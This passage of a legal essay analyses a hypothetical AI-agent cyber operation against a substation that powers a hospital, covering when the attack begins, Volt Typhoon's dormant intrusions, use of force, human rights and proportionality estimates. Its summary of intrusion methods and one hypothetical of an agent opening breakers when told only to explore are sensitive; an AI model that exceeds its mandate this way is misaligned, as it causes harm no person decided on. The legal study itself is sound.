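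This extends the ICRC's argument beyond its original subject. The 2025 paper concerns weapons that respond to sensor readings and a general profile of a target, and excludes systems that are autonomous only in other functions. Code that opens chosen breakers on a chosen date does not select its own targets. But the reason for looking at activation still applies, because once the date is set, the attack can go ahead without anyone reconsidering it.

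One reading of the law might move the start of the attack to April, even for code that needs a command. Biggio and Kastelic count seven states that treat digital data as an object that an attack can damage, two that reject the idea (Israel and Denmark), and two that want more study. If data is an object, an agent that overwrites part of a controller's program in April may already have damaged something, even though the lights stay on. Merely getting in and copying files would not be enough, as Germany and Costa Rica, which both take the expansive view, expressly say.

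### If placing the code is the attack

If the attack begins in April, State A must by then have made every judgement that the law requires before an attack. Under the ICRC's approach, people who activate an autonomous weapon must make sure that whatever it strikes will be a military objective at the time of the strike, taking account of reasonably foreseeable changes before then. So an officer who sets a June date has to judge in April whether the substation will still be supplying the command post in June, and how the outage will affect the hospital then.

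The ICRC intends this standard to be demanding, and says users can meet it only with strict limits on targets, time and place. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, similarly places the main legal calculations in a planning phase, where people set limits on an autonomous weapon and, where necessary, keep a communications link so they can override it. Neither approach lets State A predict whether the command post will have moved by June. If nobody can make a reasonable prediction, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should set the date. The duty to take precautions may support the same conclusion, since the ICRC argues that it can require a weapon that lets a person intervene if one is feasible. For the substation, that would be code that needs a command to take effect.

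Mine law also adds safeguards to compensate for judging early. The 1996 protocol requires measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limits how long certain mines can stay active. A 1907 treaty already required some naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. State A can't fence its code or warn the town without revealing the operation, but it could copy the other safeguards by giving the code an expiry date and monitoring the command post. Without those safeguards, the comparison with mines would give State A the early starting date but little of the protection that goes with it.

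An agent resembles a mine less than a timer does. The ICRC describes victim-activated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a tripwire mine has no autonomy in its critical functions, because it is only ever on or off and doesn't select targets. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but the contrast that Saito and colleagues drew applies here too, because an officer who releases an agent may not know which equipment it will choose. If the attack begins when the officer releases the agent, the officer therefore has to judge things that don't yet exist. The officer could address this by limiting the agent's choices, or by reading and approving the code before it becomes active.

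### If the trigger is the attack

The Tallinn minority's view works well when a person sends the command. An officer who has to launch the attack in June must verify the target then, using current information about the command post and the hospital. This removes most of the difficulties with delay, except for the harm that develops after the power fails.

But it would mean there was no attack between April and June, so State A could put dormant code into many of State B's substations without weighing the danger to anyone, subject only to the weaker rules on military operations. A commander could reasonably reply that states also deploy missiles without assessing proportionality for every possible launch. That comparison holds for code that needs an order to activate, but not for code set to activate on a certain date, because a deployed missile doesn't launch until someone orders it to.

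The difficulty grows if an AI agent chooses when to trigger the effect. Suppose State A tells its agent to cut the power when doing so would hurt State B's air defence most. If the attack begins only at the trigger, the agent launches it, and no person verifies the target or weighs the harm at that point. The treaty places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that these are people.

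States disagree about how much of such a judgement they may build into a machine, as SIPRI (2021) found in its study of autonomous weapons. Some states and experts treat it as a technical question and would accept a system that checks indicators before it uses force, as long as people can predict that it will apply them accurately and as its user intended. For example, the agent might confirm that the post is still drawing power from the substation before opening the breakers. Others say the rules require human value judgements that nobody can program in advance, above all about whether civilian harm is excessive. They want the user to assess proportionality before the attack.

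The 2019 guiding principles that states adopted in the UN talks don't resolve this. Under them, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but a commander can be answerable for a decision that a machine made. SIPRI points out that responsibility is a separate question from who, or what, may carry out the judgement.

A check on the power supply is easy to imagine because the answer is yes or no. Whether the outage is worth the risk to the hospital is much harder to reduce to an indicator. If a person must make that judgment but the agent alone picks the date, the person has to make it before the agent is released. The trigger theory then points to the same moment as the ICRC's, the agent's release. The two theories differ in practice only if a person has to approve the trigger.

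### Could it all be one continuing attack?

State A might object that choosing between April and June is artificial, because the whole operation is a single attack that starts with the March authorisation and ends when the power returns. This objection has some merit. Soldiers don't treat a long bombardment as over after the first shell, and duties would continue for as long as the attack did. The ICRC wants planners to collect information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It also says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend continues. If the operation is a single attack, State A would have to keep checking on the command post in May.

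The same idea could be used to weaken control. Roff and Moyes feared that one approval would come to cover a whole campaign, and dating the attack from March would make that more likely. Several states, including Australia, Britain, France and Germany, say that planners should assess military advantage from an attack considered as a whole. State A could treat the outage and months of strikes on air defences as one attack, and compare the hospital's losses with the advantage of the entire campaign. The ICRC accepts that planners may consider closely connected strikes together, for instance when drones hit several radars in an assault on one air-defence system. But it holds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits.

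March is too early for such an event to begin. State A had approved a plan, but the agent had no access to the substation and could not have harmed anybody there. The treaty separates planning and deciding on an attack from launching it, and imposes duties at both stages. So State A's planners would have had legal duties in March, before the attack began.

The idea of a continuing attack from April onwards makes more sense for code set to run on a fixed date than for code that needs a command. State A doesn't have to do anything more for the dated code to run, but a person may still be able to stop it, and the duty to cancel gives them a reason to keep checking. If the code needs a command, the attack doesn't begin until June. Calling the two months before that an attack would add little if the officer has to reassess everything before sending the command, and would do harm if it persuaded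 the officer that the assessment had already been made.

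## What limits apply when there is no armed conflict?

The rules on attacks apply only during an armed conflict, and most known cyber operations take place outside one. If States A and B were at peace, an agent could still place the same code in the same substation in April. State A would have to respect the UN Charter's ban on force, State B's sovereignty and, more debatably, the human rights of people in State B. Most of these rules depend on harm that has happened or is about to happen, so they restrain State A least while the code is dormant.

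### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of intruders waiting inside networks is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure. The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. It describes intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. The intruders had kept access to some of those networks for at least five years.

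The intruders typically got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole administrators' passwords and then used tools already on the network, so defenders had hardly any malware to find. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept their access working as staff changed passwords. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. Such access could have let them disrupt energy and water controls, but they did almost nothing except study the networks and renew their access.

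Volt Typhoon's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, so the American agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about communications between the United States and Asia, but only with medium confidence. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes Volt Typhoon as an espionage campaign and reports the assessment that it was preparing to disrupt vital services if a conflict broke out over Taiwan.

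By the time the advisory came out, American authorities had already disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its tracks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built another, citing sources who said that utilities and Energy Department facilities were affected. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) adds that the group kept changing the hijacked devices it worked through and used them to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

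Lawyers find this case hard because the same access could be used for spying or sabotage, and states generally treat spying as lawful. The claim that the intruders plan sabotage rests on an inference about their intent, and there is no outage, damage or injury to measure.

Volt Typhoon's method leaves more room for human control than malware set to go off on a fixed date. The intruders mostly kept passwords, which do nothing by themselves, so someone would still have to decide to cause an outage and could check the facts at that point. But that decision would probably come in a crisis, when officers might have hundreds of networks to choose from and little time to find out which hospitals depended on them.

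### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defence, Security Council authorisation and the target state's consent. The International Court of Justice has held that the ban applies whatever weapon a state uses. Many states therefore compare a cyber operation's "scale and effects" with those of conventional force, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a study for the Australian Army. An operation that injures or kills people, or damages property, would probably count as a use of force.

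Volt Typhoon has had no such effects, so it is not a use of force under this test. It could still be a threat of force, which legal scholars have begun to discuss. But a threat normally has to be communicated to the other side, and Volt Typhoon worked hard to stay hidden. The argument that it is a threat would be stronger if a government let its adversary know what it could switch off.

For operations that do have effects, the experts who wrote *Tallinn Manual 2.0* listed factors that governments are likely to weigh. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, names four of them. Here they are applied to the substation operation as if States A and B were at peace:

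| Factor | Question | The substation operation | Counts towards force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How serious is the harm? | Four days without power, probable deaths, and danger to 40 patients on ventilators | Yes, if people die |
| Immediacy | How soon does the harm follow? | The power fails at once in June, but people die over several weeks | Only weakly |
| Directness | How close is the link between act and harm? | The deaths depend on generators, fuel and how ill people already were | Only weakly |
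| Invasiveness | How far does the operation intrude into protected systems? | The agent gets inside a substation's control system | Yes |

Immediacy and directness both count against treating slow, indirect harm as force. The Tallinn experts reasoned that states worry more about harm that arrives quickly, because it leaves them less opportunity to settle the dispute or limit the damage. They also thought states were less likely to see an act as force when it is weakly linked to its consequences, as when economic pressure leads to a downturn.

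The reasoning about immediacy doesn't suit hidden code very well. State B can't use the two months between April and June to negotiate about code it hasn't found, but the weeks after the power fails give it some chance to limit the harm, for example by bringing in fuel or moving patients.

Severity can outweigh both factors. The Tallinn experts considered it the most important factor, and held that any physical harm to people or property that is more than trivial is enough by itself to make an operation a use of force. If several ventilator patients died because their hospital lost power, it would be hard to deny that State A had used force. The delay and the intermediate steps would matter more if the only evidence of harm were statistical, because State A could argue that one extra death is not severe enough when nobody can identify the person who died.

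A state can also use force without meaning to. Under the general rules on state responsibility, intention matters only if the particular rule requires it, and Haataja notes that lawyers don't generally interpret the ban on force as requiring it. His example is Stuxnet, which spread to computers outside Iran without releasing its destructive payload there. If it had damaged equipment in a third country, that could have been an unlawful use of force even though nobody planned it. So if an AI agent opened the breakers in April when it was only supposed to explore, State A might have used force without any person deciding to.

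Haataja thinks states can usually design offensive software to comply with the law, because they build it for a particular target and know its effects in advance. He accepts that this is less true of AI that works out its own methods. Even with conventional code, a state may know which breakers will open but not how that will affect the hospital. The ban on force gives State A a good reason to find out, but it doesn't specify when a person must do so.

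### When may the victim use force?

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack, which is a different threshold from an "attack" in the law of armed conflict. The International Court of Justice limits armed attacks to the gravest uses of force, but the United States does not distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force. Britain's examples of armed attacks include interfering with a nuclear reactor and causing widespread loss of life, or disabling an air traffic control system and bringing down a civilian aircraft. According to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020), France would also include considerable economic damage. Most governments might not consider a four-day blackout in one town an armed attack, but the United States could if people died.

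Dormant access raises the question of whether a state may act first. Many scholars accept self-defence against an imminent armed attack, but state practice is inconclusive. O'Meara's *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (2025) separates preparations that only make a future attack possible from conduct that shows a state has committed itself to one. Volt Typhoon looks like preparation, since its operators waited for years. Australia holds that a victim may act at its last opportunity to defend itself, provided the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack.

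Force must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work. A defender that finds malicious code in a substation can usually delete it, so it doesn't need to strike anyone. If it doesn't find the code, it learns of the operation only when the power goes out. The hardest case is when a government has found intruders in some networks and reasonably believes they are in others it can't identify. American officials could face this situation during a crisis over Taiwan. It would give them the most plausible argument for striking first, but that argument would rely heavily on guesses about Chinese intentions.

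Slow harm can also make a response come too late. A state acting in self-defence must do so within a reasonable time, but deaths may emerge over weeks, and Polish investigators needed more than three months just to learn how intruders had entered a heating plant in December 2025. If the power came back long ago and no further attack is likely, force starts to look like punishment, which self-defence doesn't permit.

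### The rules below force

States have three further rules to rely on when an operation falls short of force. The most contested is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Most governments that have taken a position say that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even if it involves no force, but they disagree about what counts as a violation. France and Iran appear to regard any unauthorised intrusion as a violation. New Zealand says not every intrusion is one, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule. On these views, Volt Typhoon would have broken international law just by entering a French network, but might not have by entering a British one.

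Schmitt suspects that other governments will hesitate to adopt the French position because it could bar their own operations. Dormant access may be poorly regulated for a similar reason, since many states with capable cyber forces have an interest in keeping it lawful.

There is wider agreement that operations causing physical damage or injury violate sovereignty, and Schmitt thinks the prevailing view also treats a permanent loss of function as a violation. The substation outage would violate sovereignty if people died, whatever State A intended. So would an agent sent only to map a network if it accidentally caused more than trivial damage. Interfering with a function that only governments perform, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, is a violation even without damage.

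The rule of non-intervention is less controversial but narrower. It prohibits a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, including its foreign policy. China would be doing this if it switched off American ports and power stations to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. It is much less clear that holding the access in reserve is coercive. Secrecy alone doesn't rule out coercion, since Haataja considers Stuxnet an unlawful intervention even though Iran didn't know what was happening. But Stuxnet stopped Iran from running its centrifuges as it wished, whereas Volt Typhoon hasn't changed American policy or disrupted American power stations.

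A breach of the non-intervention rule also requires an intent to coerce, so the rule offers little protection against side effects. Schmitt imagines a state that uses autonomous software to steal vaccine research. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down temporarily to check their data, which delays the vaccine. Because the state did not intend to interfere with the other country's response to the pandemic, there is no unlawful intervention, even if the delay harms many people.

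Under the remaining rule, due diligence, a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Unlike the ban on force, this rule can require action while code is still dormant. If State A's agent worked through servers in a third country and State B warned that country in May, the third country's government would have to take reasonable measures. The knowledge requirement weakens the rule, because a government is unlikely to know about a hijacked router in somebody's home, and a group that changes its routers quickly, as Volt Typhoon does, may have moved on before anyone warns the government.

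### Systems that strike back

Some governments want software that responds to intrusions automatically. Blocking hostile traffic on one's own network raises few problems under these rules. A hack-back, which disables the computers that an intrusion seems to come from, may violate another state's sovereignty or even count as a use of force. The system has to determine who attacked and how much force is needed before a person can review its conclusions.

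Haataja works through this with an imaginary defensive AI called Chaos. To use force lawfully, Chaos would have to establish which state was responsible, both technically and legally. It would then have to measure the destruction, injury and death, and decide whether they amounted to an armed attack. It would also have to conclude that passive defences and diplomacy were insufficient, and keep its response proportionate. Haataja believes programmers could code some of these judgements in advance, but thinks nobody can code others, especially whether something is an armed attack, because they depend on politics and strategy.

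Delayed harm is harder to measure. When the breakers open, nobody has died yet, so a system that responds within seconds would have to act on a very uncertain forecast of the harm. O'Meara advises states to limit their first response until they understand the full threat, but an automatic counterstrike is designed to act without waiting.

Finding out who attacked is at least as difficult. O'Meara argues that if a victim can't positively identify the attacker, necessity rules out force, however bad the attack was, and notes that this is a problem for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures. Volt Typhoon's operators, for example, sent their traffic through rented servers and hijacked routers in homes and small offices. A system that struck the apparent source might well disable the router of someone who didn't know about the intrusion, possibly in the defender's own country.

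Margulies makes the best case for responding quickly. If one state launches an all-out cyberattack on another's power grid, the victim may lose the ability to respond while it checks whether its firewalls are holding and then whether milder measures would work. Margulies would let the victim do much of this work beforehand, by testing its passive defences and its options short of force, then setting its software to respond to a sufficiently serious attack. He would also allow it limited leeway over proportionality. A state whose defence plant had been damaged could hit several of the attacker's plants, but could not destroy the whole national grid.

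This is reasonable for the defences, since engineers can learn in advance whether a firewall is likely to hold, but they can't know who will attack. The argument also applies much better to sudden operations than to slow ones, because a defender who finds dormant code has time to involve a person. Once the power is off, striking the attacker's computers may not restore it, so speed helps mainly while an attack is still spreading from one substation to the next.

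In return for this leeway, Margulies wants states to monitor the responding system with other systems, review its performance regularly, and help repair damage where feasible, including in third countries. He concedes that a binding duty of this kind is still emerging. Repair would be particularly valuable after a blackout, because restoring power sooner could prevent deaths in the following days. As a further precaution, he wants states to map an adversary's networks before any attack, through espionage if feasible. A state that followed this advice would be secretly exploring foreign networks, and the adversary would have trouble telling its operation from Volt Typhoon.

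Haataja also considers a case where Chaos finds another state's dormant malware during a period of tension. The malware could let that state shut down power grids or open the floodgates of dams. He calls automatic self-defence here "extremely problematic", since Chaos would have to judge how likely the attack was and what relations between the two states were like. Necessity would also be hard to show when Chaos could delete the malware instead.

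Below the level of armed attack, a victim state may take countermeasures. These are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make another state stop breaking the law. They must be proportionate, and the victim should normally give notice, though several governments reject that duty when notice would defeat the purpose. If the victim doesn't know who is responsible, it may be able to plead necessity instead, but only if a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest and there is no other way to protect it. Necessity doesn't justify force either.

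The law on mistakes gives governments a reason to keep a person involved. The Tallinn experts would excuse a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence, but most would not excuse a reasonable mistake about a countermeasure. Schmitt prefers to hold the state that erred responsible, since otherwise an innocent victim could not claim reparations. He adds that this becomes more appropriate as a state exercises less control over its operation. On this view, a government may still automate the decision, but a software error would not excuse it.

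### Does human rights law offer a firmer basis?

Human rights law applies in peacetime and protects individuals whether or not an operation counts as an attack or as force. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, which is influential but not binding, interprets the right to life as protecting individuals from acts and omissions that "may be expected to cause their unnatural or premature death".

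This wording suits delayed harm well. Deaths can be expected even if they come weeks after a blackout, and a death is premature even if the patient was very frail and would have died within days anyway. Because omissions count, State A could violate the right by failing to disable its code in May after learning about the hospital. Without an armed conflict, State A also couldn't justify the deaths by the military value of silencing a command post, as it could under the rule of proportionality.

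It is disputed whether State A has human rights obligations to people in State B. The main treaty protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the United States has long read this as excluding people abroad. General Comment 36 takes a wider view, but it covers people outside territory the state controls only if the effect on their right to life is "direct and reasonably foreseeable". Directness is therefore an issue here too, because State A could argue that a death from an empty fuel tank was foreseeable but not direct.

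In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed by NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station were outside the bombing states' jurisdiction. In 2025, however, it found that Russia's jurisdiction did extend to people affected by its military attacks across Ukraine. The 2025 ruling helps victims of remote force, but it concerned a large invasion, which is very different from an intrusion into one substation.

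Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use the right to life to argue for meaningful human control. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could follow the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. They object that the law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never obliges them to. A soldier can spare an enemy out of compassion, or for no reason at all, but a machine programmed to use all the force the law allows cannot. They regard the ability to refrain as part of human dignity, and therefore of the right to a life with dignity.

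Targeting law normally takes priority over human rights law on the battlefield. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that targeting law has no rule for or against human control, so human rights law can fill the gap, as some scholars say it does for privacy. They acknowledge that states may not accept this argument, that General Comment 36 raised doubts about autonomous weapons without settling them, and that a machine that greatly reduced suffering might justify giving up some control.

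Shany and Shereshevsky's reasoning favours having a person trigger the substation outage over presetting a date in the code. A person who must send the command in June can decline even when the outage would be lawful. If the code contains a date, someone has to intervene after April to stop the outage. The reasoning fits the victims less well, because it concerns people whom a weapon targets and who might hope for mercy, and nobody chose the hospital patients as targets.

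Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that their objection mostly doesn't apply to AI that only recommends targets, because a person can still refuse. They think this is true even if the person tends to defer to the machine, since soldiers under heavy pressure remain responsible for their choices. This standard is too weak for delayed harm, because an officer can be free to reject an outage but have no information about who it would harm.

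General Comment 36's wording on expected deaths is more useful, because a state can't judge what to expect without finding out what the substation supplies. That makes the right to life a better basis for control in peacetime than targeting law, which doesn't apply then. But a government that denies having human rights duties towards people abroad will not accept that it has to find this out.

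## How far down the chain of consequences must a planner look?

During an armed conflict, State A can't disregard the people who depend on the substation just because they live in another country. If cutting the power is an attack, the rule of proportionality requires State A's planners to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage. But the outage can kill people within hours or over several weeks, and the planners have to know which of these deaths to count.

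### Harm and advantage

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the source of the rule, counts all civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that an attack "may be expected to cause", but only military advantage that is "concrete and direct". Article 57 requires planners to apply the same test before an attack and again while it is under way. Lawyers generally agree that the rule is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty.

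The treaty sets a stricter condition for advantage than for harm. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 legal note on cyber operations, defines a direct advantage as one that follows from the attack without any "intervening condition or agency". Planners must disregard benefits that are remote, long-term or purely political. Gillard (2018), in the Chatham House study *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, finds no such limit on harm, which counts regardless of how many causal steps it takes or how much time passes. So State A must count a death in July, but it can't count as an advantage its hope that the blackout will push State B into negotiations by autumn.

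The advantage in the substation example is also slightly indirect, because the outage silences the command post only if the post has no working generator. State A's planners can't simply assume that the post's generator will fail and the hospital's will work. Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor who advises the Swiss high command, describes a similar link in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025). When Israeli forces reportedly shelled Gaza's only power plant in 2014, water pumping, sewage treatment, hospitals and bakeries all suffered. Other power stations would have reduced that harm but also kept the armed forces supplied, leaving little military advantage.

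### Which indirect harm counts?

For many years, lawyers applied the proportionality rule only to damage near the point of impact, but most now include indirect harm. Rule 113 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the treaty's test to cyber attacks, and its experts count any indirect effects that the people planning, approving or executing an attack should expect. The ICRC counts all foreseeable direct and indirect harm. It adds that when an object serves both civilians and the military, as parts of a power grid may, planners must consider how losing the civilian use would affect people. Planners must therefore still count harm to the town, even though the substation is a military objective.

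CCDCOE's *Proportionality* applies the same reasoning to expected deaths in a hospital emergency ward after a cyber attack on a power grid. It also collects national positions, including Austria's (2024), which counts indirect effects and temporary loss of function but excludes unforeseeable harm.

The main exception is the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. It describes the relevant harm as generally "immediate or direct" and tells commanders they need not consider "remote harms". But the manual's own examples include some indirect harms, as Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* points out. If destroying a power plant would be expected to kill civilians soon afterwards by cutting power to a local hospital, commanders must count those deaths. The essay recommends replacing the manual's wording with a sentence that covers any reasonably foreseeable harm,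 direct or indirect.

Under the manual, the ventilator patients would probably count, because they would be in danger within hours or days. It is less clear whether an 80-year-old who dies at home two weeks after the power returns would count. The manual also excludes "mere inconveniences or temporary disruptions" to civilian life, according to the ICRC's report on a 2016 expert meeting. A four-day blackout might by itself be only a temporary disruption, so an American planner would mainly have to count the deaths and injuries it leads to.

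Gillard would have planners count harm that would not happen but for the attack and that a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen. She rejects some lawyers' proposal to exclude harm that is too remote, because nobody has explained what "remote" means or how it would set a limit. She makes one exception, for harm that another actor causes and that does not come from the attack's physical effects. For example, State A would not have to count the deaths of prisoners whom State B executed in revenge for the blackout. But if sanctions delayed the repair by keeping State B from buying spare parts, State A would have to count the additional harm.

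Gillard's study does not cover cyber attacks, but her tests are easy to apply to them. If State B moved the hospital's generator in May, its decision would make the patients more vulnerable, but the loss of power would still kill them, so the deaths would count. Carbon monoxide poisoning is harder to classify because the residents choose to run a generator indoors. But they do so because the power is off, and such accidents happen in many blackouts, so it seems more reasonable to count these poisonings.

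### The substation example in numbers

The harm can change a lot between March and June, even if the code stays the same. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the town, the number of patients and the length of the outage.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 ventilator patients would die if the backup power failed. In March the hospital has a good generator, and State A's planners estimate a 10% chance that it would fail during the outage. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.10 = 1. In May, State B moves that generator to a field hospital near the front and leaves an older one behind. The chance of failure is now 60%, so by June the expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.60 = 6.

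Deaths in the rest of the town need a different calculation, because nobody can trace each one through a particular machine. Suppose that 12 of the 500,000 residents die on an ordinary day, slightly fewer than the nearly 14 in the earlier rough estimate. Over four days, 48 people would die, and a blackout that raised the death rate by 10% would kill about five more.

| Expected extra deaths | In March | In June |
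|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 1 | 6 |
| Rest of the town | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

The total almost doubles between authorisation and trigger. Testing the code again in June would not reveal this.

The estimate for the town depends heavily on the 10% rate. The next table replaces it with zero and with the rates from real blackouts given earlier in the evidence on harm.

| Rise in the town's death rate | Extra deaths in the town | Total in March | Total in June |
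|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2.4%, as in Spain over three days in 2025 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 10%, the invented rate | 4.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| 28%, as in New York in 2003 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 19.4 |

Moving the generator adds five expected deaths in every row, but choosing New York's rate instead of Spain's adds about 12. A planner could therefore change the result more by picking a different study than by checking the hospital. The total more than triples from March to June with Spain's rate, but rises by only about a third with New York's. An officer acting in good faith should probably report the whole range, because picking the lowest rate would make almost any blackout look acceptable.

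The totals also don't show how uncertain the number of hospital deaths is. In this simple model, either the backup power works and none of the 40 patients dies, or it fails and about 10 do. In March there is a 90% chance that about five people die in all, and a 10% chance that about 15 do. By June the chance of about 15 deaths has risen to 60%. A planner who reported only the most likely outcome would report five deaths in March and 15 in June, compared with averages of six and 11.

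The treaty doesn't specify which of these numbers to use. For Gillard, foreseeable harm always counts, and a low probability only reduces its weight. She would therefore include the hospital in March, with a low weight. Kolb, by contrast, thinks a sufficiently remote risk is not "expected" at all and drops out of the legal assessment. In one of his cases, a bomb might damage a nearby laboratory and release viruses. If the commander chooses a weapon and detonation height that make this very unlikely, the possible epidemic doesn't count legally, although the commander might still call off the strike as a matter of policy.

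Kolb doesn't say what percentage would be too remote. A 10% chance that 10 patients die seems far too high to ignore, but a planner who ignored it would record no expected deaths at the hospital in March. Kolb also holds that a commander need not assume the worst case and may go ahead when it is unclear whether to expect excessive harm. A commander can abuse this permission by not investigating. If State A doesn't know whether the hospital has a generator, it can often find out.

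Kolb's closest case to the substation is a power station that supplies both an army and three large hospitals. The hospitals' batteries last a few hours, the repair takes weeks, and the staff can't move all the patients. He concludes that the planner must consider what will happen in the hospitals. He contrasts this with a building used to distribute aid, where the harm might be much smaller if the aid workers could move elsewhere. For the substation, State A would need to know how many of the 40 patients other hospitals could take.

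State A may also count on a quick repair. Gillard says planners may consider repairs they can reasonably foresee, but should usually give them little weight because war is so unpredictable. She gives even less weight to relief from humanitarian agencies, and finds it perverse to justify more harm by expecting others to relieve it. In the example, if the repair took eight days instead of four and the death rate stayed the same, the estimate for the town would double to about 10 deaths.

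### What a reasonable commander should foresee

Lawyers judge an estimate by what a reasonable commander would have foreseen at the time, so State A isn't automatically at fault because more people died than it expected, nor is it excused because its officer didn't think of the hospital. The ICRC describes the reasonable commander as a person with military training and experience who uses information from all reasonably available sources in good faith. For cyber operations, those sources should include technical experts. Orr, writing for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, says commanders should also consult civil engineers about electricity and water.

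Under Article 57, planners must do everything feasible to check that an attack will not cause excessive harm. Several states interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew under fire needs to find out much less than planners with months to prepare. State A has from March to June to prepare the substation operation, so its planners are expected to find out a lot. They could look for the hospital's fuel contracts, photograph its generator building from above or ask an engineer how long its batteries last.

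Planners should foresee more as experience shows what attacks can cause. Attacks on Iraq's power system in 1991 cut its capacity to 15% of the pre-war level and, by one estimate that Kolb cites, led to about 70,000 civilian deaths. Hospitals lost capacity, vaccines spoiled and sewage went untreated. Kolb thinks commanders may not have been able to foresee these effects then, but that they are now common military knowledge. In 1999 the Pentagon's legal office wrote that a commander can't properly weigh an attack on shared infrastructure without making a reasonable effort to find out whether that infrastructure serves essential civilian needs.

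AI could further widen what planners can reasonably foresee by making consequences quicker to trace. Planners could ask a model to trace the power lines from the substation, list the hospitals and pumping stations on them, and estimate what would fail first. If this took an afternoon, it would be hard to call it infeasible. On Gillard's account of the law, what a planner can reasonably foresee depends partly on the attacker's capabilities and resources, so a military that has such a tool should look further than an armed group that doesn't.

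State A may also have the information already. Gillard notes that an attacker who has more information than the minimum must use it. Suppose the agent copied the substation's diagrams in April, and they labelled one of the outgoing lines with the hospital's name. State A would then have evidence of the danger in its own files, even if no person had opened them. It would be strange if a military could avoid the duty by letting software collect facts that its staff never read.

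A government shouldn't be able to escape the duty by never running the analysis either, if running it was practical.

However, a model's forecast is limited by its data. A model can trace wires much more easily than it can find out that a truck took a generator away in May, which it would miss unless someone had seen and recorded it. A better map of the grid can't settle whether deaths will rise by 2.4% or 28%. A model might also list hundreds of ways a blackout could hurt people, many of them far-fetched, or invent a connection that doesn't exist, so a person would still have to judge which consequences deserve weight.

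Militaries have fairly detailed procedures for estimating the damage that bombs cause. *Distinction & Proportionality in Cyberwar* (2017) found no established method for cyber attacks, so assessments were subjective and largely inconsistent. The ICRC recommends adapting the procedures for bombs and notes that states rarely publish how they estimate the effects of cyber operations. The adapted procedures would have to give much more weight to indirect effects because, according to an older study by the US National Academies, these almost always matter more than a cyberattack's direct effects on computers.

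Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, thinks that proportionality works in much the same way for cyber attacks as for any other kind. The legal test is the same, but his example of a weapon that hardly raises the issue is Stuxnet, which its makers designed to affect only particular equipment. Neither that design nor a perimeter inside a network protects people who depend on the machine the code is meant to stop.

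A good estimate can also help planners find a less harmful way to attack, which Article 57 requires them to choose if feasible. If the command post has its own line, the agent might open only the breaker for that line and leave the town's power on. This could cut expected deaths to almost zero in both March and June. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2019) reaches a similar result under a different rule, which says that when a discrete part of a grid becomes a military objective, only that part may be attacked.

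### Why the law has no number

No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths destroying a command post can justify. Military advantage and human life have no common unit, and the same target can matter enormously one week and hardly at all the next. Gillard therefore describes "excessive" as "a wide but not indeterminate standard". Military manuals give clear examples of attacks that do and don't meet it. Bombing an ammunition depot while a farmer ploughs beside it would not be excessive, but bombing a single fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be. An estimate of six or 11 deaths for an air-defence post falls between these examples.

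The ICRC's draft of Additional Protocol I used "proportionate", but some states would not accept the word, and the final text prohibits "excessive" harm. According to the ICRC's later commentary, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgment" if they act in good faith.

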